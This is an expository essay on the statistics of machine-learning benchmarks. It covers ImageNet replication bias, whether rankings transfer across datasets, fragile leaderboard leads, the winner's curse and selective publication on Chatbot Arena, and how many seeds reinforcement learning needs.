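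Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the old and new images were not truly matched. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is. If 80% of all workers would click on it, seven or nine of a particular ten might. These errors average out to zero, but they still biased the match because the old and new images came from different pools. ImageNet's makers had already removed the doubtful pictures, whereas the Flickr candidates were search results that still included many doubtful ones.

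An invented example shows why the pool matters. Suppose 90% of workers pick a clear image and 60% pick a doubtful one, and there are no other kinds. Of the ImageNet images, 80% are clear, compared with 30% of the Flickr candidates. Now take one image from each pool, each picked by eight out of ten workers. The ImageNet image has an 87% probability of being clear, so we would expect about 86% of a large group of workers to pick it. The Flickr image is more likely to be a doubtful one that was picked unusually often by chance, and its expected rate is only 72%. The matching procedure treats the two images as equivalent. Over thousands of images, it therefore selects a new test set whose images are harder than their measured pick rates suggest.

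Nobody could have noticed this from the readings, because the researchers had matched on them. Engstrom and colleagues compare it to two piles of coins, one fair and one rigged to always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair ones that landed heads each time, those coins have the same record as the rigged ones, and only more flips will distinguish them.

The team then measured again, showing every image to 40 new workers, with old and new pictures mixed in the same grids. The old images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set, which had appeared two points ahead, was actually four and a half points behind. Both figures are higher than before, probably because the team screened its workers more strictly. If the team's explanation was right, noisier readings should also make the new test set harder. They tested this on the original data by repeating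 the matching with five workers' readings per image instead of ten, and the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14.

Engstrom and colleagues estimated how the models would have scored on new images that were truly as recognisable as the old ones. Weighting the images by the 40-worker readings reduced the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those readings were also somewhat noisy, so a milder version of the same bias remained. Correcting for it with a statistical model reduced the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, which means about 8 of the 11.7 points were an artefact of how the test set was replicated.

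Several things could account for the rest. Workers differ in how readily they select any image. Both the original screeners and the recent workers had approved the old images, while only the recent workers had approved the new ones. Some of the rest may also be overfitting. The correction weakens one piece of evidence against that, because each point of accuracy gained on the old test set now corresponds to a gain of 1.01 points (give or take 0.09) on the new one, instead of 1.11. But this still doesn't show diminishing returns. *The Benchmark Lottery* cites a separate analysis of machine learning competitions on the platform Kaggle, which likewise found no significant overfitting from reuse in classification tasks.

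### Does the order hold on other data?

A careful copy of ImageNet is an easy test of whether a ranking of models holds on new data. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tried to build a dataset as unlike ImageNet as possible, keeping only its size of 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each. The classes are an arbitrary assortment that includes cleats and batter, whereas ImageNet has 147 categories of dog. A program chose the images from a huge web crawl using only their captions, and no person checked the labels. They trained nine well-known network designs from scratch, ranging from AlexNet to a 2022 design, with an equal tuning budget for each. Accuracies ran from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs finished in exactly the same order, with similar relative gains. That order was easy to preserve, however, because the designs' ImageNet accuracies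 span 28 points, an average gap of 3.5 points.

In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) used captions to rebuild ImageNet. The new pictures within each class were far more varied than the originals, and models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on them. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the models' ranking stayed stable here as well.

Gains on ImageNet transfer less reliably to pictures that come from outside the web. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) further trained 19 ImageNet models on six practical tasks, such as grading eye disease from retina scans, spotting diseased cassava leaves and naming animals in camera-trap photographs. Among models that score above 70% on ImageNet, roughly everything after 2014, ten more points on ImageNet brought less than half a point on four of the six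 tasks. An earlier study by Kornblith and others had found consistent gains on 12 datasets, but Fang and colleagues discovered that all 12 came from web searches.

They also checked whether the tasks were too easy to leave room for improvement. On the retina scans, the winner of a Kaggle competition had reached 0.936 on the contest's scale. With more varied training images and extra data, a 50-layer network got 0.896, and a 152-layer network of the same family, which ranks higher on ImageNet, got 0.890. So there was room to improve, but a higher ImageNet ranking did not lead to a better score.

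Sometimes the ImageNet ranking even reverses on another dataset. In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) drew 500 network designs at random, all requiring about the same amount of computation, and trained each of them on ImageNet and eight other datasets. The designs that did well on ImageNet also did well on pictures of 291 insect species, but they tended to do badly on photographs of power lines and of natural scenes.

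Tuggener and colleagues then tested a hypothesis, as Hooker would have asked. The Insects dataset had the most classes after ImageNet, so they guessed that the number of classes determines which designs perform best. They deleted random classes from ImageNet without changing the remaining images. With 100 classes, the designs ranked in nearly the same order as with 1,000, but the order changed more as they removed more classes. With two classes, it had practically no relation to the original order. A control experiment separated this effect from the effect of having fewer images. When they matched each of the other datasets with the version of ImageNet closest to it in number of classes, the rankings agreed better for every dataset.

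The results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies compared different kinds of designs. Salaudeen and Hardt compared famous designs from a decade of progress, which differed greatly in quality. Tuggener and colleagues compared random designs that needed the same amount of computation, so the details of a dataset had more chance to affect the results.

Rankings can also carry over outside vision. *SHELF* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for sorting texts by subject, ranked 24 embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, and compared the order with those on two collections of real texts. On an earlier, smaller panel of models, the rank correlations with the real collections were 0.877 and 0.777, where 1 means an identical order. With the full panel, all the comparisons met a standard set in advance. The two real collections agreed more closely with each other,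 at 0.958, so the synthetic texts are a good but imperfect stand-in for real ones.

### Why order can survive when scores do not

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Every image has a difficulty and every model a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the skill minus the difficulty. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

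accuracy = Φ((skill − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Take two models with skills of 1.2 and 0.8, and a variance of 1. When the mean difficulty is 0, they score 80.2% and 71.4%. Raise it to 0.5 and they score 69.0% and 58.4%. Both lose more than ten points, the weaker model loses more, and the order stays the same, which is the pattern in the rebuilt ImageNet. Recht and colleagues warn against taking this for the true explanation. A single skill per model would make the order the same on every dataset, which the power-line photographs contradict.

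Hardt also starts from the contrast between accuracies, which seldom carry over from one dataset to another, and rankings, which often do. He therefore regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. A flaw that distorts one model's score often distorts the others in the same way. Suppose a tenth of the labels are wrong at random. A model that is right 80% of the time then scores about 72%, and one that is right 70% of the time scores about 63%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still ranks higher. His group has proved that someone ranking models with labels from unreliable annotators should collect only one label per example, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

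This doesn't explain why reuse did so little harm. One possibility comes from the Ladder, a leaderboard that Blum and Hardt designed to resist attacks like the one with random answer sheets. The Ladder reports a new score only if that score clearly beats the best so far, so entrants learn little from each attempt. Blum and Hardt remarked that researchers already behave rather like this, since they build on record-breaking models and ignore the rest. Recht and colleagues mention another possibility, that standard training methods produce models too similar for anyone to exploit the test set much. Their data did not favour either explanation.

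Even the best-supported rankings may no longer reliably separate the top models. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer and colleagues (2020) relabelled the images more carefully and compared models' old and new scores. The two scores rose together among the weaker half of the models but were less closely related among the best, several of which matched the new labels better than ImageNet's original labels did. Hardt doubts that the stability of ImageNet rankings extends to language models. Nobody outside a company knows how much of a test its model saw in training, and when a benchmark averages many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can change the order at the top.

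### A reason to switch

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that a model's accuracy on ImageNet doesn't predict its accuracy on other photographs, but that the ImageNet ranking is a sound guide to which model will do better on them. The ranking is often all people need. In 2012, AlexNet's 11-point lead was reason enough to drop the older methods for it, and results from later contests and datasets have supported that decision.

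AlexNet was a large convolutional network trained on graphics processors with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and a single score can't show how much each of these contributed to its lead. Researchers widely adopted dropout and other techniques because they raised ImageNet scores. This works as long as the next task resembles ImageNet. A clinic that screens retinas needs to know which improvements depend on having a thousand classes of web photographs, and the leaderboard doesn't show this. Fang and colleagues investigated by training the models on retinal scans. Training images with more varied colours and angles raised scores by 0.03 on the contest's scale, while newer network designs brought no significant gain.

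## Ten public leaderboards: what a top rank shows

AlexNet won its contest by 11 percentage points, but leads at the top of a leaderboard are now often tiny. In January 2025 the best language model on one ranking for MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, led the runner-up by 0.07 points. Researchers use the phrase "state of the art" for both large and small leads. YongKyung Oh of the University of California, Los Angeles, searched the abstracts of 20,610 papers that six large AI conferences accepted in 2025 and found the phrase in 5,974 (29%).

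Oh published the counts in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, together with an audit of ten public leaderboards. Oh argues that readers expect a "state of the art" model to have the best average score, lead by enough to matter, win on most tasks, and stay ahead if the benchmark changes slightly. The audit measured how often leading models meet these expectations.

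### Three checks on a lead

Suppose model A has a lower average error than model B over k tasks. For each task i, let

δᵢ = B's error on task i − A's error on task i,

so that δᵢ is positive where A does better. Oh then computes three quantities:

- effect size = average of the δᵢ / standard deviation of the δᵢ
- win rate = number of tasks with δᵢ above zero / k
- breakdown point = smallest number of tasks whose removal costs A its lead / k

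The effect size, Cohen's d, compares A's lead with how much that lead varies from task to task. To find the breakdown point, Oh removes A's best task, then its next best, and so on until B catches up. A's lead counts as fragile if the effect size is 0.2 or less, the win rate is 0.6 or less, or the breakdown point is 0.2 or less.

Here is an invented example with five tasks:

| Error rate (%) | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
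|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 21 | 31 | 16 | 12 | 18.0 |
| Model B | 20 | 20 | 30 | 15 | 11 | 19.2 |
| B minus A | 10 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1.2 |

A would top the leaderboard, but its lead fails both checks. It beats B on only one task in five, a win rate of 0.2. Without task 1, A averages 20.0 and B 19.0, so the breakdown point is 1/5.

A's lead passes the effect size check, because 1.2 divided by the standard deviation of 4.92 is 0.24, which is above the threshold of 0.2. If A leads on one task and ties with B on the others, the effect size is always 1/√k, where k is the number of tasks, however big the lead. A lead that rests on a single task therefore always passes the check on a benchmark with fewer than 25 tasks.

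None of this makes B the better model. Someone whose work resembles task 1 should choose A, which halves the error there.

### Half of the comparisons fail

On each leaderboard, Oh compared every pair among the top 20 models, or among all 14 for time series. Of the 1,702 pairs, 891 (52%) failed at least one check.

| Leaderboard | What the models do | Tasks | Fail effect size | Fail win rate | Fail breakdown point | Fail at least one |
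|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | answer exam questions | 57 | 23% | 34% | 35% | 39% |
| LiveBench | answer newly written questions | 21 | 22% | 39% | 36% | 44% |
| Open ASR | transcribe speech | 8 | 30% | 35% | 32% | 46% |
| Open VLM | answer questions about images | 29 | 26% | 21% | 41% | 42% |
| VBench | generate video | 16 | 22% | 34% | 47% | 54% |
| TabArena, binary | sort table rows into two classes | 30 | 28% | 38% | 59% | 61% |
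| TabArena, multiclass | sort table rows into several classes | 8 | 44% | 42% | 52% | 59% |
| TabArena, regression | predict a number from a table row | 13 | 3% | 47% | 55% | 58% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | forecast time series | 72 | 29% | 46% | 57% | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | forecast time series | 72 | 55% | 60% | 75% | 75% |

*The 72 forecasting tasks are 18 datasets, each with four forecast lengths.*

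The leading models are the hardest to separate, at least on HELM MMLU, the only leaderboard where Oh varied the number of models. Among the top ten, 53% of pairs failed a check, compared with 39% among the top 20 and 20% among the top 60. Most claims to be state of the art concern the top few models.

Oh concludes that adding tasks to a benchmark doesn't help settle the order. Oh drew random subsets of the subjects in HELM MMLU and found that 30% of pairs failed at least one check with seven subjects, compared with 39% with all 57.

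That conclusion holds only for what the three checks measure. The effect size and the win rate depend on how evenly a lead is spread over the tasks, and adding more tasks of the same kind won't make it more even. The breakdown check becomes harder to pass as the benchmark grows. With seven tasks, a pair of models fails only if removing a single task reverses their order, but with 57 it fails if removing the 11 tasks most favourable to the leader does. More tasks do make each model's average more precise, but the checks don't measure that precision.

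### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

Oh argues that the chosen thresholds are lenient, in response to the possible objection that different ones would make the problem disappear. An effect size of 0.2 is conventionally considered small, and 0.2 is also a customary limit for breakdown points in robust statistics. The required win rate of 0.6 is well below the 0.75 that an earlier study recommended for calling one algorithm better than another.

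Oh also varied the thresholds one at a time. On HELM MMLU, the share of fragile pairs stayed above 30% throughout. When Oh lowered the required win rate to a bare majority on all ten leaderboards, the share ranged from 35% to 75%. Oh writes that it was above 50% on every benchmark even under the most lenient setting, but it was below 50% on five of the ten. In total, 841 of the 1,702 pairs were fragile at this setting, just under half.

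Changing one threshold at a time is also a weak test, because a pair that no longer fails one check may still fail another. If the differences between two models follow a bell curve, all three checks depend only on the effect size. A pair then needs an effect size above 0.2 to pass the first check, about 0.25 to reach the required win rate, and about 0.35 to pass the breakdown check. The breakdown check is therefore the strictest, so relaxing the other two should change little. This fits the results, in which the breakdown check had the most failures on eight of the ten leaderboards.

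A pair of models that fails a check can still be in the right order. On HELM MMLU, 142 of the 190 pairs differed significantly on the Wilcoxon test, which tests whether the task-by-task differences tend to favour one model. On the same leaderboard, 75 pairs failed a check, so at least 27 were both significantly different and "fragile". On the speech leaderboard, which has only eight datasets, 103 pairs passed all three checks, but only 17 differed significantly.

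Oh's reply therefore partly succeeds. Under any of these thresholds, many leading models lack the advantage that readers would assume from "state of the art". Whether this is true of more than half of comparisons depends on the settings.

### The winner's curse

The three checks take the scores as given, but a score also depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. The model with the highest score has usually had some luck with the tasks, so its score tends to overstate its ability. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize's value the most.

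Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, simulated two models with true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5% and tested both on 500 tasks. Each score had a standard error of 2.2 points, more than four times the gap between the models. The winner scored 51.5% on average, although its true rate averaged 50.3%, and the worse model won 43% of the time. The more models compete, the more the top score tends to overstate the winner's ability. If ten equally good models had independent errors in their scores, the top score would exceed their true rate by about 1.54 standard errors, or 3.4 points, on average. Real models are tested on the same tasks, so their scores tend to err in the same direction and the excess is smaller.

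To estimate the excess on real leaderboards, Xu and colleagues drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, with repeats allowed, and ranked all the models on it. They measured how far the winner's score in that sample exceeded the same model's score on the full benchmark. They repeated this 5,000 times, averaged the differences and scaled the average down because the samples were smaller than the benchmark and therefore noisier. They also used the samples to count how often each model took each rank, and grouped models whose likely ranks overlapped into one tier.

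| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected top score | Models in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| WildBench (requests from real users) | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| LiveBench (following instructions) | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |

Xu and colleagues examined 14 benchmarks in all. The correction was more than one point on seven, and several models shared the top tier on 12. They captured the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in February 2026, and its top score had risen 13 times during 2025. Seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated excess of 0.9 points. A rise that small may still be real, because the previous record was probably inflated too, but it is weak evidence of progress.

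They checked the method by splitting each benchmark in half, picking a winner on one half and scoring it again on the other. The correction reduced the winner's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. But it can overcorrect, as in a simulation where the winner led by ten points and it subtracted 0.18 points when the true excess was under 0.01.

A longer benchmark does help here, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Halving the excess takes about four times as many tasks.

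### Testing many versions and publishing one

A company can bring the winner's curse on itself by testing many versions of a model in private and publishing only the best score. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site's operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

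probability that model i beats model j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)),

where θ is a model's strength. They choose the strengths that best fit all the votes, then rescale them to numbers in the region of 1,000 to 1,500.

The top of this ranking can be very close. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of a breakdown point to individual votes. They searched for the most influential votes and found that removing two of them, 0.003% of the data, put a different model first. Removing two votes at random would be very unlikely to have this effect.

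*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private models that Meta tested on the site before it released Llama 4 in 2025. It also identified ten from Google. The site's operators did not require companies to publish the scores of models they withdrew. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

The team also tried the practice. They submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

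LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the error margins of the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that publishes the best of many scores benefits from that noise. The margins were about ±21 points. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

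Simulations by Singh and colleagues suggested larger gains, but the paper gives conflicting figures, with about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. The operators objected that these numbers depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes come in.

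New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck. But if the versions really differ, the company keeps the one that the site's voters prefer, and its advantage lasts. The operators consider this good because they think a benchmark should help people find the best model. But a rival that submits only one version doesn't get this advantage, and Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory that had tested models privately. The operators replied that any provider may do so.

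The site, now called Arena, still allows private testing. Under the policy that Arena (2026) published in April, a model that a company tested before release keeps a "preliminary" score until it has enough new votes. The policy does not require companies to say how many versions they tried.

Nobody can fully correct for the selection without knowing how many hidden versions there were. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how many there could be before a lead stopped being statistically significant. A single model needs a lead of about 1.64 standard errors to pass a one-sided 5% test. If it is the best of 27 versions, the most cautious correction raises this to about 2.9. Versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, so picking the best one benefits less from luck. Depending on how similar they are, 27 versions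 may need the same correction as 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

Yang and Chen applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average on six benchmarks. They compared 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers. In 391 pairs the lead was too small to pass the ordinary test, even assuming no hidden versions. The first-placed model led by 2.61 standard errors. Under the most cautious correction, that lead would hold up if the provider had tested 11 versions, but not 27. The 27 comes from a different leaderboard, so this isn't evidence that any provider here picked the best of that many versions.

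### What to write instead

Oh proposes that researchers match their wording to their results, not that they pass the three checks before they publish. Model A's designers could write that it "has the lowest average error (18.0% against 19.2%), wins on one task in five, and owes its lead to task 1". This requires no new experiments. Oh warns that readers may take even "ranks first on this benchmark" as a claim of general superiority unless the win rate and effect size are reported with it.

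An engineer choosing a model today may care only about the average. Oh accepts that the average helps to find good models, but notes that someone who picks a chemistry tutor by its overall MMLU score may get one that is weak in chemistry. Researchers arguably know all this already, but Oh says this hasn't changed their habits, because bold claims help a paper and conferences don't penalise them. Medicine faced a similar problem and introduced CONSORT, a checklist of what authors must report about a clinical trial. Oh wants conferences to ask reviewers whether a paper's claims match its statistics.

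Leaderboards could also rank by win rate, which would be harder to manipulate. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many MMLU subjects a developer would have to train on directly to put a given model first. For the typical model, it was 16 of the 57 subjects when the leaderboard ranks by average score, and about 44 when it ranks by average win rate. Very high scores on a few subjects can raise an average a lot, but under the win rate each subject counts only once, however high the score. However, the win rate ignores the size of each win. In the five-task example, it would put B ahead of A, although B wins four tasks by one point each and A wins one by ten.

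### Why did A win?

Even a perfectly reported ranking doesn't explain why A does so well on task 1. The three checks, like the p-value in the birdsong example, would give the same results whatever the reason. But the breakdown point shows that A's lead depends on task 1, so an experimenter could start by asking how that task differs from the other four.

Oh acknowledges that the audit doesn't explain why some leaderboards are more fragile than others, and Oh's suggested explanations are untested. Oh thinks the rankings of language models may be steadier because the top models have similar designs, but one could just as easily expect similar models to be harder to separate.

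The two forecasting leaderboards come closer to a controlled experiment, because they have the same 14 models and the same 72 tasks and differ only in the scoring rule. One averages the absolute errors, and the other averages their squares, which gives the largest errors much more weight. If a few datasets with large errors can decide a ranking, the squared version should be more fragile, and it was. With squared errors, 75% of pairs failed at least one check and 55% failed on effect size, compared with 62% and 29% with absolute errors.

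## Reinforcement learning: the cost of a reliable ranking, and a smaller experiment

Oh's audit took each model's score as given. In reinforcement learning the score itself is hard to pin down, because programs learn by trial and error, and two runs that differ only in their seed can end far apart. The learning program is the agent, and the world it acts in, such as a game or a simulated robot, is the environment. At each step the agent observes the environment's current state, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. A good policy earns a high return, which is the sum of the rewards in one episode (a single attempt from start to finish), usually with later rewards counting for less:

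return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 10 on the seventeenth step adds 10 × 0.99¹⁶, or about 8.5, to the return.

Jordan and colleagues asked how many seeds are needed to rank such agents reliably. The number was so large that they recommended adding a different kind of experiment, which they demonstrated on a small grid.

### What a reliable ranking costs

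Nobody can check a ranking without knowing the right one, so the team first produced something close to it. They ran eight standard algorithms in fourteen small, classic environments, such as balancing a pole on a cart or crossing a grid of 25 or 100 squares. They ran each algorithm about 334,000 times in each environment, roughly 37 million runs in all, and treated the results as the truth.

They then simulated ordinary studies by drawing runs at random from this store. They drew 1,000 studies at each of six sample sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds per algorithm and environment. In each study, they rescaled every algorithm's scores, averaged them over the environments, and computed a 95% confidence interval around the average. If the intervals work, all eight should contain the true scores in at least 95% of the studies.

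The intervals came from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed runs, much as Xu and colleagues resampled benchmark tasks, and averages each new sample. The spread of the averages over 10,000 samples gives the interval. The weakness of the bootstrap is that it can only draw on observed runs. If an algorithm fails completely in 5% of its runs, a study with five seeds has a 77% chance of containing no failures, and its interval will then be too narrow and too high. With 100 seeds, that chance is 0.6%.

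The number of seeds needed for reliable intervals depended on how the score weighted the environments. With equal weights, the paper gives 50 seeds in one place and more than 100 in another. Jordan and colleagues also tried adversarial weights, which come from a mathematical game and prevent any algorithm from ranking first just because the weights suit it. When only the environments had adversarial weights, the intervals needed 100 seeds. When the algorithms used for rescaling had them too, the intervals were reliable from about 10 seeds, but only because they were so wide. The team advised against relying on bootstrap intervals from fewer than 100 seeds.

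A valid interval can still be too wide to separate two algorithms. At 100 seeds, the average width was 0.150 with equal weights and 0.183 with adversarial ones, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. The team therefore counted how many algorithms had intervals that overlapped the leader's. Adding environments reduced the overlap, but separating algorithms of similar quality took hundreds or thousands of seeds. With adversarial weights, finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more unless it won in every environment.

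Highly cited papers of the time used one, three or five seeds. If a run takes two hours, five seeds for each of the 112 combinations of algorithm and environment take 47 days on one machine, and 1,000 seeds take 25 years.

The figure of 1,000 reflects a demanding standard. Jordan and colleagues counted two algorithms as different only if their intervals did not overlap, which takes about twice as many seeds as testing the difference directly, and they wanted all eight intervals to be right at once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) had found similar intervals reliable with ten runs on a set of Atari games, though too narrow with three. But it checked one algorithm at a time and used the median or the average of the middle half of the scores, which a rare disastrous run hardly changes. Jordan and colleagues kept the ordinary mean because they cared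 about algorithms that work reliably on every problem, and it takes more runs to support a claim about reliable performance than one about typical performance.

For a plain comparison of two methods, a standard formula gives the number of seeds that each needs:

seeds = 15.7 × (σ / Δ)²

where Δ is the true gap between the methods and σ is the standard deviation from seed to seed. With that many seeds, a 5% significance test detects the gap four times out of five. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models by reinforcement, measured a σ of about five points. A five-point gain then needs 16 seeds per method, a three-point gain 44 and a two-point gain 99. Its writers concede that most of their own two-point gains were not defensible until they did this calculation.

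Reporting has improved more than sample sizes have. *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration, reports bootstrap intervals and calls them the accepted practice, but uses five seeds throughout. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds on eight environments to see what smaller samples would have shown. On average, the interval extended 90% of the mean score to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Three seeds were not enough to rank the methods, and the benchmark's main results use ten.

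Jordan and colleagues concluded that researchers should soften their claims about rankings and present them as examples of what can happen. They also recommended experiments on narrower questions, for which a significant answer is feasible.

### A question for a four-room grid

The team's survey of NeurIPS 2022 had shown that some researchers were already doing this. It covered 188 reinforcement learning papers, 44 of which were set aside because their main contribution was theoretical. Of the other 144, 131 ranked methods, 73 contained an ablation, 49 gave qualitative illustrations and 51 contained a scientific test, with some papers counted in more than one category. Researchers also use some ablations to investigate why a method works, so the count of 51 may be a little low.

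The team's own example concerns exploration. An agent that has found one reward tends to go back to it and learn nothing about the rest of the environment. The usual remedy is to take a random action occasionally, but this finds good policies slowly. Jordan and colleagues studied two stronger remedies, which they added to Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state and updates the estimates as it goes.

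One remedy pays the agent for novelty. Its reward becomes

reward + β / √(number of times the agent has taken this action in this state),

where β sets the size of the bonus. With β at 1.5, the bonus is 1.5 after one try and 0.15 after a hundred.

The other changes where episodes begin. Instead of always starting in the same place, the agent starts in a state it has already visited, chosen with probability

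(1 / visits to this state) / (sum of 1 / visits over all visited states).

If the agent has visited three states 1, 4 and 20 times, it restarts in them with probabilities of 77%, 19% and 4%. It never restarts in a state it hasn't visited, so it still has to reach new states by itself.

The environment was a grid divided into four rooms, with two goals. One goal was ten steps from the start and gave a reward of 5, and the other was seventeen steps away and gave a reward of 10. A third of the time, the agent moved as if it had picked one of the other three directions. The grid was small enough to count visits to every state exactly and to compute the best policy.

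The question was whether exploration methods quickly improve the policy in every state or only in the states that the agent often visits. A return measured from the start cannot answer it, so the team measured the distance between the learned policy and the best one:

distance = √( sum over all states of (v(s) − v*(s))² ).

Here v(s) is the expected return from state s under the learned policy, and v*(s) is the highest return possible for an agent that, like the agents here, sometimes acts at random. Suppose three states have best possible returns of 8, 6 and 4, and an agent gets 8, 5 and 2. If every episode starts in the first state, the agent's score is perfect, but its distance from the best possible returns is √(0 + 1 + 4), or about 2.2. It would earn only half the best possible return if it started in the third state.

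The team ran each algorithm 100 times, including plain Sarsa(λ) and a version that started each episode in a uniformly random state. The exploration methods improved the policy over more of the grid than plain Sarsa(λ) did, and the restart rule improved it over more of the grid than the bonus did. The restart rule performed much like uniformly random starts, which suggests that the variety of starting states matters more than the details of the rule.

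None of the methods came close to the best policy, which surprised the researchers. They suspected the cause was the step size, the fraction by which each new experience shifts an estimate. They had fixed it at 1/12, so the estimates kept moving with every random slip. If that is the cause, shrinking the step size over time should narrow the gap, but they left that experiment to others.

Two smaller experiments used the same grid. In one, the team predicted that a larger β would make the agent spread its visits more evenly over states and actions, and tried six values from 0 to 5. The prediction held, though the effect was strong at first and weakened as the bonuses shrank. With β at 5, the agent practically ignored the real rewards until the bonus had worn off, and with β too low it stayed trapped at the nearby goal. If a benchmark had tested the bonus at a single β, the result would have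 depended on the value chosen.

In the other, they predicted that an agent with the restart rule would spend more time in the room farthest from the start than an agent with only the bonus. It did, at every level of randomness and for both values of β they tried. This evidence is weaker, because the rule itself places the agent in the far room once the agent has been there.

The main hypothesis could also have been more precise, since nobody said beforehand how large an improvement would count as "quickly" or "in every state". But the experiment identified a plausible cause, the variety of starting states, which a table of returns from a single starting state would not have shown.

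### Why more options helped

Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, made sharper predictions in a later experiment on a similar grid. They studied option-critic, a 2017 algorithm that learns several sub-policies, called options, and a rule for when each one stops and another takes over. An option might be "walk to the next doorway". Option-critic agents reach the goal faster as they get more options, and researchers took this as evidence that planning in longer chunks helps. Liu and Jing tested that explanation with 350 seeds.

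The gain remained when every option had to stop after a single step, though it should have vanished if longer chunks were the reason for it. In a version of the task that penalizes the agent for each step, the original algorithm needed 963, 821, 377 and 117 steps on average with one, two, four and eight options. The single-step version of the algorithm needed 963, 822, 384 and 123.

Liu and Jing then looked for the real cause. The algorithm's original settings multiply each early estimate by 250, so the first action that looks slightly good gets a probability above 99.9%, and the option almost never tries another action in that state. The researchers knew the best actions in every state, so they could count the states in which an option was stuck on a bad one. A typical option was stuck in about 60% of states, however many options the agent had. But the chance that all of an agent's options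 were stuck in the same state fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight, so the extra options served as backups.

This also implies that an agent whose options keep exploring should not need spares. Liu and Jing trained an agent for 500 episodes, copied it, and continued training both copies, with one copy's options taking a random action 10% of the time. They then switched off that randomness and computed each copy's expected number of steps to the goal.

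| Options | Steps without random actions | Steps with random actions in training | Seeds that improved (of 350) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 | 350 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 | 344 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 | 211 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 138 |

*Averages over five versions of the grid that pay a reward only at the goal.*

One option with exploration did as well as eight without it. Someone who had only the original scaling result would have recommended more options, which take more memory and training. A well-chosen question can also reduce the number of seeds needed. The effect in the first row was so large that all 350 seeds showed it, and a handful would have been enough.

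### From a small grid to a large problem

In a grid, the agent can store a value and a visit count for every state. A video game or a robot has far too many states for this, so a neural network has to estimate both, and it treats similar states alike. An idea that works on the grid may fail in these larger settings because the network's estimates are poor.

Jordan and colleagues therefore warn against simply asking whether exploration method X beats method Y on a large problem, since the result would depend on both the exploration idea and the network. They would ask how the two connect, for example whether the network tracks visits well enough to give sensible bonuses. They suggest that researchers who can do only one run save a copy of the agent partway through, switch its exploration method, train it briefly, measure the change, and then restore the copy to try the next method. Liu and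 Jing's two branches follow much the same design.

Liu and Jing also tried two larger versions of their task, with continuous movement and neural networks. Two ways of adding exploration again repaired the options. Liu and Jing could no longer count the stuck states, because nobody can list the states or the best actions in them. The evidence for why the repair works therefore comes from the grid.

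The restart rule has a more basic limit, which is that only a simulator lets a researcher put an agent into any chosen state, as Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) point out in a position paper on how researchers use simulators. A program that controls a data centre's cooling cannot return the building to an earlier state. The finding about varied starts is therefore much more useful to someone who wants the best policy for a simulator than to someone who uses the simulator to study learning in the real world. The 2024 paper, which White also co-wrote, does not draw this distinction.

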